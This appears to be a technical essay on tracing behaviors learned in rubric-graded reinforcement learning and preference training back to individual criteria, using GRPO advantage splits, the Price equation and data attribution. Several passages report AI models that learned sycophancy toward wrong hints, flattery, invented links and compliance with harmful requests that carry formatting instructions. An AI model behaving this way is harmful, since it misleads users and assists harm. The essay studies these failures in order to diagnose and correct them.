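Zhu and colleagues use a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Standard GRPO does both. The standard deviation in this group is 0.373, which gives the earlier advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The split stays exact because standard GRPO divides every contribution by the same number. But the standard deviation depends on all the verdicts, so each criterion also affects the size of the others' contributions, and the split doesn't show this.

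If every answer in a group meets a criterion, or none does, the criterion contributes nothing, whatever its weight. If the saved verdicts are right, an investigator can use them to rule out any direct influence from such criteria on that training step. When the judge misreads a criterion, the split still attributes the resulting effect to that criterion.

### What reaches the model

Standard training uses only the total. If A and B had equal weight, answer 2 would gain 1/4 from A and lose 1/4 to B. Its advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from it, although it did one thing right and one thing wrong. Zhu and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the contributions cancel out.

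Because every token gets the same total, training discourages answer 3's question about medication, even though that question earned +1/6 from B. Conflicts like this are common. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model on Gunjal and colleagues' prompts, at least one criterion conflicted with the answer's overall advantage in 54.6% of medical answers and 50.4% of science answers. An answer counts even if only one criterion conflicts, so these percentages don't measure the share of feedback that training wasted.

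CoCA (criterion-aware credit assignment) is meant to assign each criterion's contribution to the tokens responsible for it. The software runs the model over a finished answer once with the ordinary prompt and once with the criterion added, and measures how much the criterion changes the model's prediction at each token. Tokens where the prediction changes more get a larger weight for that criterion. The weights average 1, so the criterion's overall contribution to the answer stays the same. To save computation, the software does this only for the two criteria with the largest contributions to each answer and spreads the other criteria's contributions evenly across the tokens.

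Suppose the medication question takes up half of answer 3, and its tokens get 1.6 times an even share of B's contribution and 0.5 times an even share of A's. Each of those tokens then has an advantage of 1.6 × 1/6 − 0.5 × 1/3, or +0.10, so training reinforces the question. Each token in the other half has an advantage of 0.4 × 1/6 − 1.5 × 1/3, or −0.43. The average across the answer is still −1/6. Blame is harder to assign than credit here because answer 3 failed A by leaving something out, so none of its words are at fault. The method assigns the blame wherever knowing about A would most have changed the next word, which might be where the advice should have started.

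Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in separate runs for medicine and science, and averaged the scores on seven tests.

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Standard rubric training (even spread over tokens) | 60.3% |
| CoCA | 64.5% |
| CoCA with the shares shuffled among tokens | 53.1% |

These figures have no error bars, and a gain of 4.2 points would be only modest evidence by itself. The result for shuffled shares is more convincing. Shuffling keeps the same token advantages but assigns them to the wrong words, and it left the model worse than no training. The effect of a criterion therefore depends partly on which words receive its credit, and splitting the reward answer by answer can't show this.

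Rubric training can also make a model worse at things the rubric rewards. After standard training on medical prompts, the model met 36.7% of the criteria it had failed before, but failed 10.8% of those it had met. With CoCA, these rates were 46.3% and 8.6%. So if the model has stopped asking about medication, an investigator can't assume that the rubric lacked a criterion for it.

Some developers also let rubrics influence a model without any reward. In self-distillation, the model learns to imitate the predictions it makes when it can see the rubric. Self-distillation alone lowered the average score in Zhu and colleagues' tests to 50.4%, and adding it to standard rubric training lowered that method's score from 60.3% to 56.7%. Its influence doesn't appear in the rewards, so a developer that combined both methods could split every advantage correctly among the criteria and still miss it.

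### How a trait can spread without a reward

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) argue that if a trait tends to occur in a language model's high-scoring answers, reinforcement learning makes the trait more common even when the reward does not include it. They call this trait hitchhiking. Something similar happened when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone in 1959. Within a few generations, the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

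Their derivation takes only a few lines. Let p be the probability that the model gives a particular answer before an update, and p′ the probability afterwards. The ratio ω = p′/p shows how much more or less likely the answer has become. Let s be the answer's trait score, for instance 1 if it opens with sympathy and 0 if not, and let s′ be its score after the update. The trait's average level T changes by

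ΔT = Σ p′s′ − Σ ps = Σ pωs′ − Σ ps

where the sums run over all possible answers. Writing s′ as s + Δs separates this into two parts:

ΔT = (Σ pωs − Σ ps) + Σ pωΔs

Probabilities always add up to 1, so the average of ω under the old model is 1. That makes the part in brackets a covariance, meaning the average of a product minus the product of the averages:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection shifts a population's average trait between parents and offspring. The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when the answers that became more likely tend to have the trait. The other term, transmission, accounts for changes in the trait scores of the answers themselves.

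Transmission is zero for a trait that depends only on the text, since an answer that opens with sympathy still does so after the update. Transmission matters when the measurement depends on the model, as it does for a pattern in the model's internal activity. It would also matter if a developer used the model being trained to judge its own answers for the trait, because the judge would change along with the model.

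The Price equation holds for any kind of training, but it contains neither rewards nor criteria. To trace a trait back to a criterion, we need an assumption about how an answer's reward affects its probability.

### Dividing a trait's growth among the criteria

The next step is a derivation for an idealized update and goes beyond the Price equation itself. Suppose that an update multiplies each answer's probability by exp(η × advantage), where η is the learning rate, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. For a small η, exp(η × advantage) is close to 1 + η × advantage. Advantages average zero, so the rescaling makes no difference at this level of precision, and ω ≈ 1 + η × advantage. Substituting this into the selection term and splitting the advantage by criterion gives

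ΔT ≈ η × Σⱼ (wⱼ / W) × Cov(cⱼ, s)

where W is the total weight. Each criterion's share is its relative weight times the covariance between its verdict and the trait. Standard GRPO divides the whole sum by the standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose answers 1, 2 and 3 to the chest-pain question open with sympathy ("I'm sorry you're in pain") and answer 4 doesn't. No criterion mentions sympathy. To keep the arithmetic short, we also assume that the model can write only these four answers and that all four are equally likely.

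| Answer | Opens with sympathy | Verdict on A | Verdict on B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward averages 1/2, sympathy averages 3/4, and their product averages (1 + 2/3 + 1/3 + 0) / 4 = 1/2. The covariance of reward and sympathy is therefore 1/2 − 1/2 × 3/4 = 0.125. The verdicts on A and B also each have a covariance of 0.125 with sympathy. Multiplying these covariances by the criteria's relative weights gives 0.083 for A and 0.042 for B, so A accounts for two thirds of the total and B for one third.

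Without the division by the standard deviation, the formula predicts that a learning rate of 0.1 will raise the rate of sympathetic openings from 75% to 76.25%. The exact update gives 76.24%. With a learning rate of 1, the formula predicts 87.5% but the exact result is 85.8%, so the two shares no longer add up to the change.

A single group is too small for this kind of estimate. If four answers with this much variation were a random sample, the covariance would have a standard error of about 0.08. Over the 153,600 answers in the medical training of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, it would be about 0.0004 if the answers varied as much and were independent. Unlike retraining, this method can easily detect small effects, because the developer only needs to score the trait on answers it has already saved.

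The idealized update is the weak point because it adjusts each answer's probability separately. In a real network, all answers depend on the same parameters, so an update that reinforces answer 1 also makes similar answers more likely, including answers to other prompts. Answer 4 could become more likely despite its negative advantage if its wording is close enough to answer 1's. The change in an answer's probability therefore depends on the advantages of all the training answers, each weighted by how similarly that training answer and the answer in question affect the parameters.

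For a small, plain gradient step, the criteria's contributions would still add up, but calculating them would require the gradients as well as the verdicts, which is much more work. In practice, the contributions add up only approximately, because many optimizers rescale the step for each parameter separately and GRPO's limit on the size of an update cuts off some changes.

### Why a share is not an effect

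A supplies two thirds of the covariance while it is in the rubric, but deleting it would not remove two thirds of the push towards sympathy, even if the idealized update were accurate. Without A, the reward is the verdict on B, and its covariance with sympathy is 0.125, the same as when A was included. Under standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, the figures are 0.335 with A and 0.25 without it, so deleting A would remove a quarter of the push. As in the ablations, removing one criterion gives the others more influence.

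The covariance also doesn't show why sympathy and A go together. Careful answers may tend to both express sympathy and meet A, or the judge may be more willing to mark A as met when an answer sounds caring. The saved verdicts could be identical in the two cases, but a better judge would fix the problem only in the second.

An investigator could tell these explanations apart without training anything, by adding or deleting the sympathetic opening in saved answers and running the judge again. Soubki and colleagues recount a similar experiment from 1982, in which Malte Andersson glued extra feathers to the tails of some male long-tailed widowbirds, and those males had more success in mating. A correlation between tail length and mating success could not have shown that longer tails caused the success.

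Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, states the causal requirement in its behavioral selection model, which is meant to predict what motivations training will produce. In that model, training selects a pattern of thinking to the extent that the pattern leads to behavior that causes its own selection. A sympathetic opening meets that description if it raises the judge's score. An opening that merely accompanies good advice doesn't cause its own selection, but it would spread just as fast as long as the two occurred together. The difference would appear if the developer changed the judge or the prompts.

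Redwood Research's model also accounts for how likely each pattern was to begin with, and the covariance has a related limit. Training can't select for a trait that appears in none of the answers or in all of them. Once the trained model opens every answer with sympathy, the covariance with every criterion is zero. An investigator who examined only the last weeks of training would then find no effect, even if criterion A had caused the whole change earlier. The calculation has to cover the entire run, so the developer must have kept the answers and verdicts from the start.

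Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows an unwanted trait that training reinforces only because it accompanies rewarded ones. The chest-pain example shows a possible drawback. Cancelling the covariance between reward and sympathy takes a penalty of 2/3, as much as an answer earns by meeting criterion A. With that penalty, the reward's covariance with advising urgent care falls by half, from 0.167 to 0.083, and its covariance with asking about medication falls from 0.083 to zero. The model would stop learning to ask about medication, because only sympathetic answers in this group did so. A larger and more varied group would reduce the effect, but it is hard to penalize a trait that accompanies good answers without also penalizing those answers.

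### Tests of the accounting

Soubki and colleagues began with a simulated model, a table of probabilities for 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. Every answer has a hidden quality and a trait that may be correlated with it. Quality alone determines the answer's chance of a reward. Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. The Price equation reproduced these changes, as expected when every probability is known.

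Soubki and colleagues then trained a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Most versions of the training included hints from a user, such as "Another person suggested D", which were correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the version. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. To measure sycophancy, they took 512 other questions, gave each two different wrong hints, and checked how much the model's answers changed with the hint.

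The models trained on hints that were right at least half of the time ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test. The models trained on less accurate hints, or on none, ended up barely affected by wrong hints. For each kind of training, the Price equation's final estimate, averaged over three runs, was within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means the answer always follows the hint.

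In the third test, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of Qwen3.5-2B while they trained it on arithmetic word problems for 20 steps. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of separate features. The researchers froze the layers in which they measured the features, so transmission was zero. The estimated and measured changes in the features from step to step had a correlation of 0.98.

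Because the Price equation is true by definition, this agreement shows only that a limited sample of answers, such as the 2,048 per update in the hint experiment, is enough to estimate it, at least for small models and short answers. To estimate the selection term, Soubki and colleagues measured each answer's probability before and after the update rather than deriving the term from the reward, and they used test questions that had no part in training. As they point out, the method accounts for changes after they happen and doesn't forecast them. None of the experiments used a rubric, so they don't test the split by criterion.

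The feature experiment offers some evidence on whether rewards alone are informative. Before training, Soubki and colleagues picked the five features with the most positive correlations with reward, the five with the most negative, and five with almost none. The positively correlated features generally became more active during training, the negatively correlated ones generally became less active, and the rest stayed near their starting levels. The size of a change was harder to predict. The features levelled off after three to five steps, although the model's accuracy kept improving. So a correlation with reward seems to be a fair guide to the direction of change, at least for features with unusually strong correlations.

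The simulation and the hint experiment also confirm that the Price equation can't show whether a trait causes reward or is only correlated with it. The equation fitted equally well in the simulation, where the trait had no influence on reward, and in the arithmetic training, where copying a usually correct hint was itself a way to earn reward.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses the same question. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, and reports verifying it across reinforcement-learning pipelines. The researchers want to find the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address the root cause. They also hope that measurements will provide a common basis for testing arguments that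 are mostly qualitative today.

### Following the criteria themselves

A developer can also apply the accounting to the criteria by treating "meets criterion j" as a trait and tracking its rate through training. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) did a simple version of this in *Autorubric*, using their open-source software for rubric scoring. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 80% of 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-curated criteria. The software scored each criterion in a separate call to the judge, but the reward was the usual single total.

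On the 81 held-out prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at the best of ten checkpoints. Criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most, while some about content and facts remained unmet. The evidence is tentative because Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the criteria by keyword, used four groups of answers per checkpoint, and chose the best checkpoint on the same prompts they used to report the gain. When they generated new answers and had a different judge score them, the gain shrank to 0.023, which could be due to chance.

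The idealized update suggests one reason factual criteria might lag. A criterion's own contribution to its growth is its relative weight times p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that already meet it. At equal weight, a formatting rule that half of the answers follow gets a push of 0.25, while a fact that 2% of them mention gets about 0.02. Any further change in the factual criterion comes from its covariance with other criteria, which can be negative, for instance if answers that follow the formatting rule tend to omit the fact.

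The answers on the held-back prompts also became a third shorter on average, falling from 1,097 tokens to 733, although length showed no steady trend over the training batches. A developer could use the saved verdicts to calculate which criteria the shorter answers tended to meet, but would still have to change those criteria and train again to find out whether any of them made the answers shorter.

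## Can data attribution lead from a behavior to a criterion?

Data attribution estimates which training examples contributed to a behavior. In the clearest case so far, researchers used it to trace a harmful habit in a released model to the preference pairs that taught it. They did not trace the habit to a criterion, although a judge with a rubric had picked the winner in every pair. Going from preference pairs to a criterion looks feasible. It is harder for reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own training examples.

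### How attribution methods score an example

Retraining the model without each example in turn would give the answer directly, but *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this usually takes too much computing. Influence functions, which come from the robust statistics of the 1970s, estimate the result from a single trained model. They give the change in a behavior if one example counted slightly more in training:

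influence of example z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, and L(z, θ) is its loss on example z, which measures how badly it predicts that example. The gradient, ∇, lists how much a quantity changes as each parameter increases slightly. The function f measures the behavior and must change smoothly with the parameters, so researchers usually replace the behavior's rate with the average log-probability of some answers that show it.

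Training on z pushes the parameters in the direction −∇L. How far they move depends on the rest of the data, through the Hessian, H. This matrix contains the second derivatives of the total training loss, so it measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The same push moves the parameters less in a sharply curved direction, where even a small move makes the model much worse on other examples, than in a nearly flat one. Multiplying by H⁻¹ accounts for this difference, and multiplying by ∇f converts the movement into a change in the behavior.

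The simplest possible model is an average. Removing the 10 from the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 lowers their average from 4 to 2, a change of −2. The influence function estimates this change as −(10 − 4)/4, or −1.5. It underestimates the change because it uses the curvature of the loss with the 10 still included. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) report in *Rescaled Influence Functions* that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing data, especially when a model has at least as many parameters as training examples.

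The Hessian of a 7-billion-parameter model would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it, often with a method called EK-FAC, or use methods that don't need it, such as gradient similarity. At learning rate η, a training step on z changes f by about −η ∇f · ∇L(z). A method called TracIn adds up these changes over all the steps that used z. LESS, a variant for language models, compresses the gradients and accounts for the optimizer that most developers use.

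Activation similarity compares the model's internal activity instead. For a preference pair, the software runs the model over both answers, averages the activity at one layer over each answer's tokens, and subtracts the rejected answer's average from the preferred answer's. It does the same for a pair of answers, one with the behavior and one without. The example's score is the cosine of the angle between the two differences, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. This takes little compute, but it assumes that the behavior corresponds to a direction in the model's activity. A high score shows only resemblance, so the researcher still has to change the data and retrain to test whether the example contributes to the behavior.

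### The OLMo 2 study

Xiao and Aranguri (2026) did that in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* with OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute publishes its training data and intermediate checkpoints, which few developers do. To build the preference data, its researchers collected answers from a pool of 20 language models, and GPT-4o graded them by a rubric. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the preferred one, and a random other answer became the rejected one. The institute used the resulting 378,341 pairs for direct preference optimization.

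Xiao and Aranguri looked for behaviors without choosing one in advance. They took prompts from real users, compared the model's answers before and after preference training, and measured how closely each change resembled what training on a random sample of pairs would produce. Then they clustered the results. One cluster reflected heavier use of bold type, and another reflected longer replies to greetings. A third contained harmful requests that the model had refused before preference training and complied with afterwards.

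Some of these requests included a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. On 120 prompts of this kind, with 100 answers each, the 7-billion-parameter model gave a harmful answer 7.63% of the time. It almost never did so for the same requests without the formatting instruction, and before preference training it almost never did so with or without the instruction. A 32-billion-parameter version complied 25% of the time. GPT-5-mini judged the answers, and a human who checked 500 of its labels agreed with 90.6% of them.

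To trace the habit, Xiao and Aranguri averaged the activity differences for 150 other prompts that triggered it. When they added this average to the activity of the earlier, safe model, that model's rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 29% on requests with a formatting instruction and barely changed on those without. So the average seems to represent this habit and not harmfulness in general. They then ranked all the pairs by similarity to the average. Near the top they kept finding harmful requests for which GPT-4o's grades had favored an answer that complied over one that refused.

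They either removed the top-ranked pairs or swapped the preferred and rejected answers in them, then retrained from the same checkpoint. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after retraining.

| Pairs chosen by | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 switched | 12,000 switched | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
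| Gradient similarity (LESS) | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Activation similarity | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| A judge's toxicity ratings | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Xiao and Aranguri highlight reductions of 63% from removing 30,000 pairs and 78% from switching them, both relative to the unmodified model. Switching 30,000 random pairs alone lowered the rate to 4.96%, so a fairer comparison is with the random controls, which gives reductions of 57% and 67%. Random switching probably helps because it weakens preference training as a whole. It also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 72.5% to 68.5% and raised its refusals of safe requests from 6.8% to 10.8%, both changes back towards the earlier checkpoint. Removing pairs had little effect on the mathematics score.

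The published margins of error reflect variation between prompts, not between training runs. The unmodified model and the three models trained with random pairs removed give a rough idea of the variation between runs. Their rates range from 6.67% to 8.18%, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs gave a rate 3.8 points below the random control, which is a large enough difference to be convincing, but smaller differences in the table, such as 2.86% against 3.61%, are not convincing.

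Activation similarity was also the cheapest method. Xiao and Aranguri estimate that ranking the whole dataset costs $30 with activation similarity, $320 with LESS and $500 with a language model as judge, not including retraining.

Xiao and Aranguri next examined the 20 models that had written the answers. They counted how often each model's preferred answers appeared among the 3,000 top-ranked pairs, picked the four most over-represented models, and removed every pair that contained an answer from any of them. With the best version of the ranking, the rate fell to 1.17%, the lowest in the study. An investigator who knew which labeler had judged each pair could total the scores by labeler in the same way.

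This result doesn't establish that those four models were to blame. They wrote the preferred answer in about a quarter of all pairs, so this experiment removed at least three times as much data as the largest filter, and it had no control that removed four random models. The toxicity judge's ranking identified four entirely different models, which had written only 8.5% of the preferred answers, and removing those cut the rate to 3.03%. The harmful pairs evidently came from many models, as one would expect if the problem was in the grading.

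### Would it work for other behaviors?

Refusal may be an unusually easy case. In *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, a July 2026 post, Rosser and Lee applied several attribution methods to supervised fine-tuning of the newer OLMo 3. To save computing, they trained a small add-on to the model with about 25,000 examples. They studied seven behaviors, including refusing harmful requests, using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behavior, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that seemed most responsible and retrained. This generally worked no better than removing the same number at random, except for refusal.

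Both attribution methods did better than random selection in a separate test. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which are known to make a model misbehave more broadly, with 6,000 harmless ones. A model trained on the mix gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing 6,000 examples at random lowered this to 13.9%, while removing the 6,000 chosen by EK-FAC lowered it to 12.2%, and removing those chosen by activation similarity lowered it to 6.1%. A language model that read each example found nearly all of the risky ones, and removing the examples it chose lowered the rate to zero.

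Rosser and Lee suspect that the model already had the other habits before fine-tuning, as part of a general assistant character that almost any fine-tuning data brings out. When they trained the model only on coding problems, it still began to present both sides and lean liberal, but it did not refuse more. If they are right, no small set of fine-tuning examples is responsible for those habits, and neither is any criterion used to select the examples. They also found that removing bold type from the training examples did not make the model use it less, but a commenter on their post reported a quick replication in which removing it from the right examples did.

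Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, got similar results with influence functions. They studied whether four small models would decline to answer unanswerable questions, and selected the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples with the highest influence scores and the 2.5% with the lowest. They then deleted these examples or doubled their weight, the kind of change whose effects influence functions are meant to predict. The changes had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and often did no better than the same changes to random examples.

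Rewriting the answers in the selected examples worked much better than deleting the examples. In a follow-up on safety, the unmodified model scored 0.792 on a test of refusing harmful requests. Deleting the examples that most encouraged refusal, according to their influence scores, lowered the score to 0.784, while deleting random examples lowered it to 0.763. Changing the answers in the selected examples to refusals raised it to 0.880, compared with 0.795 for the same change to random examples, although the model also refused many more safe requests. Influence scores can therefore show where new text would have the most effect without showing that the old text caused the behavior, and an investigator needs evidence of that cause to assign responsibility.

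### Inspecting the pairs before training

Researchers can also use preference data to identify likely behaviors before training on it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) ran a sparse autoencoder over both answers in each pair of Dolci, the open preference dataset used for OLMo 3. They grouped the features into concepts, such as religious discussion or stock refusal phrases, and compared how often each concept appeared in preferred and rejected answers. They predicted that training would make a concept more common if it appeared more often in the preferred answers.

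Bhalla and colleagues tested the predictions by training Llama-3.1-8B on the data. Across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the concepts changed, compared with 58% for particular kinds of prompt. The researchers point out that many of these kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model visibly.

The inspection revealed pairs that favored complying with unsafe requests, and the trained model did worse on safety tests than it had before preference training. The same problem had occurred with OLMo 2, but in this later dataset the researchers could see it before training. They also found pairs that encouraged flattery in answers about speculative physics. Other pairs encouraged links in answers on sensitive topics, and the model made up most of those links.

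Preventing one behavior without affecting others was harder. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop the model from learning one formatting habit, such as bold type, its use of emojis, tables and other formatting changed too. They also tried to suppress four behaviors specific to certain prompts. All four became less common on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically reliable. If training data links two habits this closely, an investigator may be able to trace them only to a group of criteria that reward a general style.

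### From pairs to criteria

The OLMo 2 study traces the behavior only as far as pairs and source models. To reach the rubric, an investigator would have to find out which criterion put the harmful answer ahead in the top-ranked pairs. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an earlier model from the same institute, describes this kind of grading. GPT-4o rates each of four answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not on harmlessness, and the answer with the highest mean rating wins.

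Suppose OLMo 2's judge used the same criteria and gave these ratings to two answers to a harmful request that set a word limit. The numbers are invented.

| Criterion | Answer that complies | Answer that refuses | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3 | 2 | +0.25 |
| Instruction-following | 5 | 1 | +1.00 |
| Honesty | 4 | 5 | −0.25 |
| Truthfulness | 4 | 5 | −0.25 |
| Mean | 4.00 | 3.25 | +0.75 |

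The refusal would win if the rubric dropped instruction-following (4.00 to 3.67) or added a harmlessness criterion that rated the harmful answer 1 and the refusal 5 (3.60 to 3.40). Dropping helpfulness would leave the harmful answer ahead. Among the existing criteria, instruction-following therefore seems the likely cause, and it would explain why a formatting instruction matters, since that gives the harmful answer one more instruction to follow. But the rubric's fault may be the missing harmlessness criterion, which an investigator who only tested removing existing criteria would not find.

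Four steps would take the investigator from the pairs to a tested claim about a criterion:

1. Recover the ratings on each criterion for every answer to the prompts in the top-ranked pairs. These ratings exist when a developer builds the pairs. The judge prompts in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), which follow the Tulu 3 guidelines, supply the guideline for one aspect and ask for a rating and a reason for each answer. If the developer didn't save the ratings, the investigator can run the judge again, provided the same version is still available.
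2. For each criterion, count how many of the top-ranked pairs would have a different winner without it. The same count for random pairs shows whether the criterion is unusually decisive in the harmful ones.
3. Rebuild the preference data without the suspected criterion. This takes all the original answers, not just the two in each pair, because a third answer may now have the highest mean.
4. Retrain from the same checkpoint and measure the rate of harmful answers. Separate runs should leave out each of the other criteria, and another set should add harmlessness.

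Rebuilding the entire dataset would measure the criterion's total effect, but removing instruction-following everywhere would probably make the model worse at following instructions in general. The investigator could also rebuild only the top-ranked pairs to test whether the criterion caused the behavior through those pairs.

This experiment would take far fewer runs than testing one line in one prompt's rubric, because the same four criteria would apply to every pair. With a standard deviation of 0.7 points between runs, the formula for ablations gives about eight runs per condition to detect an effect of 1 point. There would be six conditions (the full rubric, four versions with one criterion missing, and one with harmlessness added), so the experiment would take about 48 runs. Two or three runs per condition might be enough to detect an effect of 2 points, although the standard deviation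 was estimated from only four models.

Existing results are little help in predicting what the experiment would find. Xiao and Aranguri tried one ranking based on a combined rating of toxicity and instruction-following, and concluded that it generally did worse than toxicity alone. But in their six comparisons, it did better in three and worse in three.

A record of where each answer came from can make such tests easier. For each of the 256,000 answers in UltraFeedback, an earlier preference dataset, the developers added a randomly chosen principle, such as honesty or harmlessness, to the prompt and recorded it. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, uses these records to test directly how an honesty instruction affects a model's writing. It adds that preference pairs can't isolate the effect of a single phrase,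 because the two answers differ in other ways too. Ratings for each criterion would reduce this problem but not remove it, because they would show why an answer won but not which of its features the model learned.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder

Preference pairs exist before training starts, so an investigator can remove one and leave the rest unchanged. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed dataset, because the model generates its own examples during training. Removing one answer changes the next update, so the updated model generates different answers, which then change later updates.

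In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by looking at one round of training at a time with PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO derives. Within a round, the examples are fixed, so a version of TracIn can measure how each one affects either a particular action or the expected reward. They then remove some of the examples that appear to reduce the reward and continue training. When they trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model to write less toxic text, the method discarded about half of the examples and cut the total running time to roughly a quarter. But each score describes one update rather than the finished model, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores have no clear counterfactual meaning.

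Whether an example appears to help or harm can change once later training rounds are counted. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines an example's influence as the change in the final model if training had continued without it, including the changes to answers generated later. Its estimate tracks the effect through both those answers and later parameter updates. In a simulated spacecraft landing, some examples looked harmful within a single round but helped over several.

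To check the estimates, the researchers removed sets of examples, retrained for two rounds and compared the actual effects with the predicted ones. On two simulated robots, the rank correlations were 0.19 and 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect ranking, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. The new method is better, but still far too weak to attribute a behavior to particular examples. Ignoring the altered answers made almost no difference, and doing so would save a lot of computing if this held generally. However, changes in the answers have little time to build up over two rounds, and *RL-IF* warns that the result may not hold elsewhere.

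Two more methods choose examples by their effect on training. RFT-Inf, which Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Understanding Data Influence in Reinforcement Finetuning*, compares an example's gradient with the average gradient of all the examples to estimate how removing that example would change the final training reward. In *Influence-based Online Experience Selection for Effective RLHF*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) filter out harmful examples during training, using a method that works with GRPO as well as PPO.

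A score based on reward is unsuitable when the rubric itself may be at fault. Suppose criterion A makes the chest-pain model send people with pulled muscles to the emergency room. An answer that teaches the model to do this raises the reward, so these methods would score it as a good example. The investigator would have to replace the reward with a measure of the behavior, such as the log-probability of a needless referral. Hu and colleagues' version for particular actions already uses this kind of measure.

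When the reward comes from a reward model, the investigator can first explain why that model gave a bad answer a high reward. The reward model was trained on a fixed set of preference pairs. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, represent the bad answer by its features inside the reward model. They then search for nearby pairs whose feature differences, when averaged with weights, come as close as possible to that representation. They make the reward model unlearn those pairs and retune the language model. This explains the high reward, but the language model may have produced such answers before reinforcement learning began.

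For rubric training, the last step from examples to criteria is simpler than for preference pairs. It follows from combining gradient similarity with the split of the advantage, although the result still needs testing against real ablations. In a plain gradient step, an answer changes the behavior f by about η × advantage × g. Here g is the product of two gradients, that of f and that of the answer's log-probability, and it shows how much making this answer more likely would strengthen the behavior. The advantage is a sum of contributions from the criteria, so the effect splits in the same way:

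effect of criterion j on f ≈ η × Σᵢ (contribution of j to answer i) × gᵢ

In the chest-pain example, answer 2 gained 1/3 from criterion A and lost 1/6 from criterion B. If its g is 0.6, A strengthens the behavior by 0.2η through this answer and B weakens it by 0.1η. Unlike the covariance formula, this calculation accounts for the effect of shared parameters.

The developer would need the verdicts, the answers and the model's parameters at each step, and would have to compute a gradient for every answer. The sum would still leave out how each update changes later answers, and a criterion's share would not equal the effect of deleting it. These shares are probably most useful for choosing which few criteria to test by retraining.

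## What is lost when models write the criteria and judges apply them?

The methods described so far treat a criterion as a fixed line of text and a verdict as a correct reading of it. Suppose a calculation attributes a third of a behavior to criterion A. That third can't be attributed to a physician if a model wrote A or changed it during training, or if the judge credited answers for something A doesn't cover.

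### What "the author of this line" can mean

Rubric expansion means using a model to write, split, rewrite or add criteria. In its mildest form, a model drafts criteria from an expert's answer. In Gunjal and colleagues' sodium bicarbonate example, the dose of 150 milliequivalents came from the reference answer, but a model made the dose a separate criterion and labeled it essential. If the trained model recommends the wrong dose, the reference answer is the place to check, but if it gives exact doses where a doctor would give a range, the cause is more likely the model that wrote the rubric.

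*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) starts with human-written rubrics and has a model add criteria during training. Each time a prompt comes up, the software pairs eight answers from the current model with eight from an earlier version. OpenAI's o3-mini then lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. Its instructions require it to base each criterion on one of the answers, not on its own knowledge alone. After the software merges duplicates, about eight new criteria remain.

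The added criteria cover things the original rubrics miss. In one example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the only original criterion is that the answer mention limewater turning milky. An answer that does so gets full marks whether it adds an irrelevant remark about solubility or the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Rezaei and colleagues report that training with the added criteria yields gains of up to 8% over training on the original rubrics alone.

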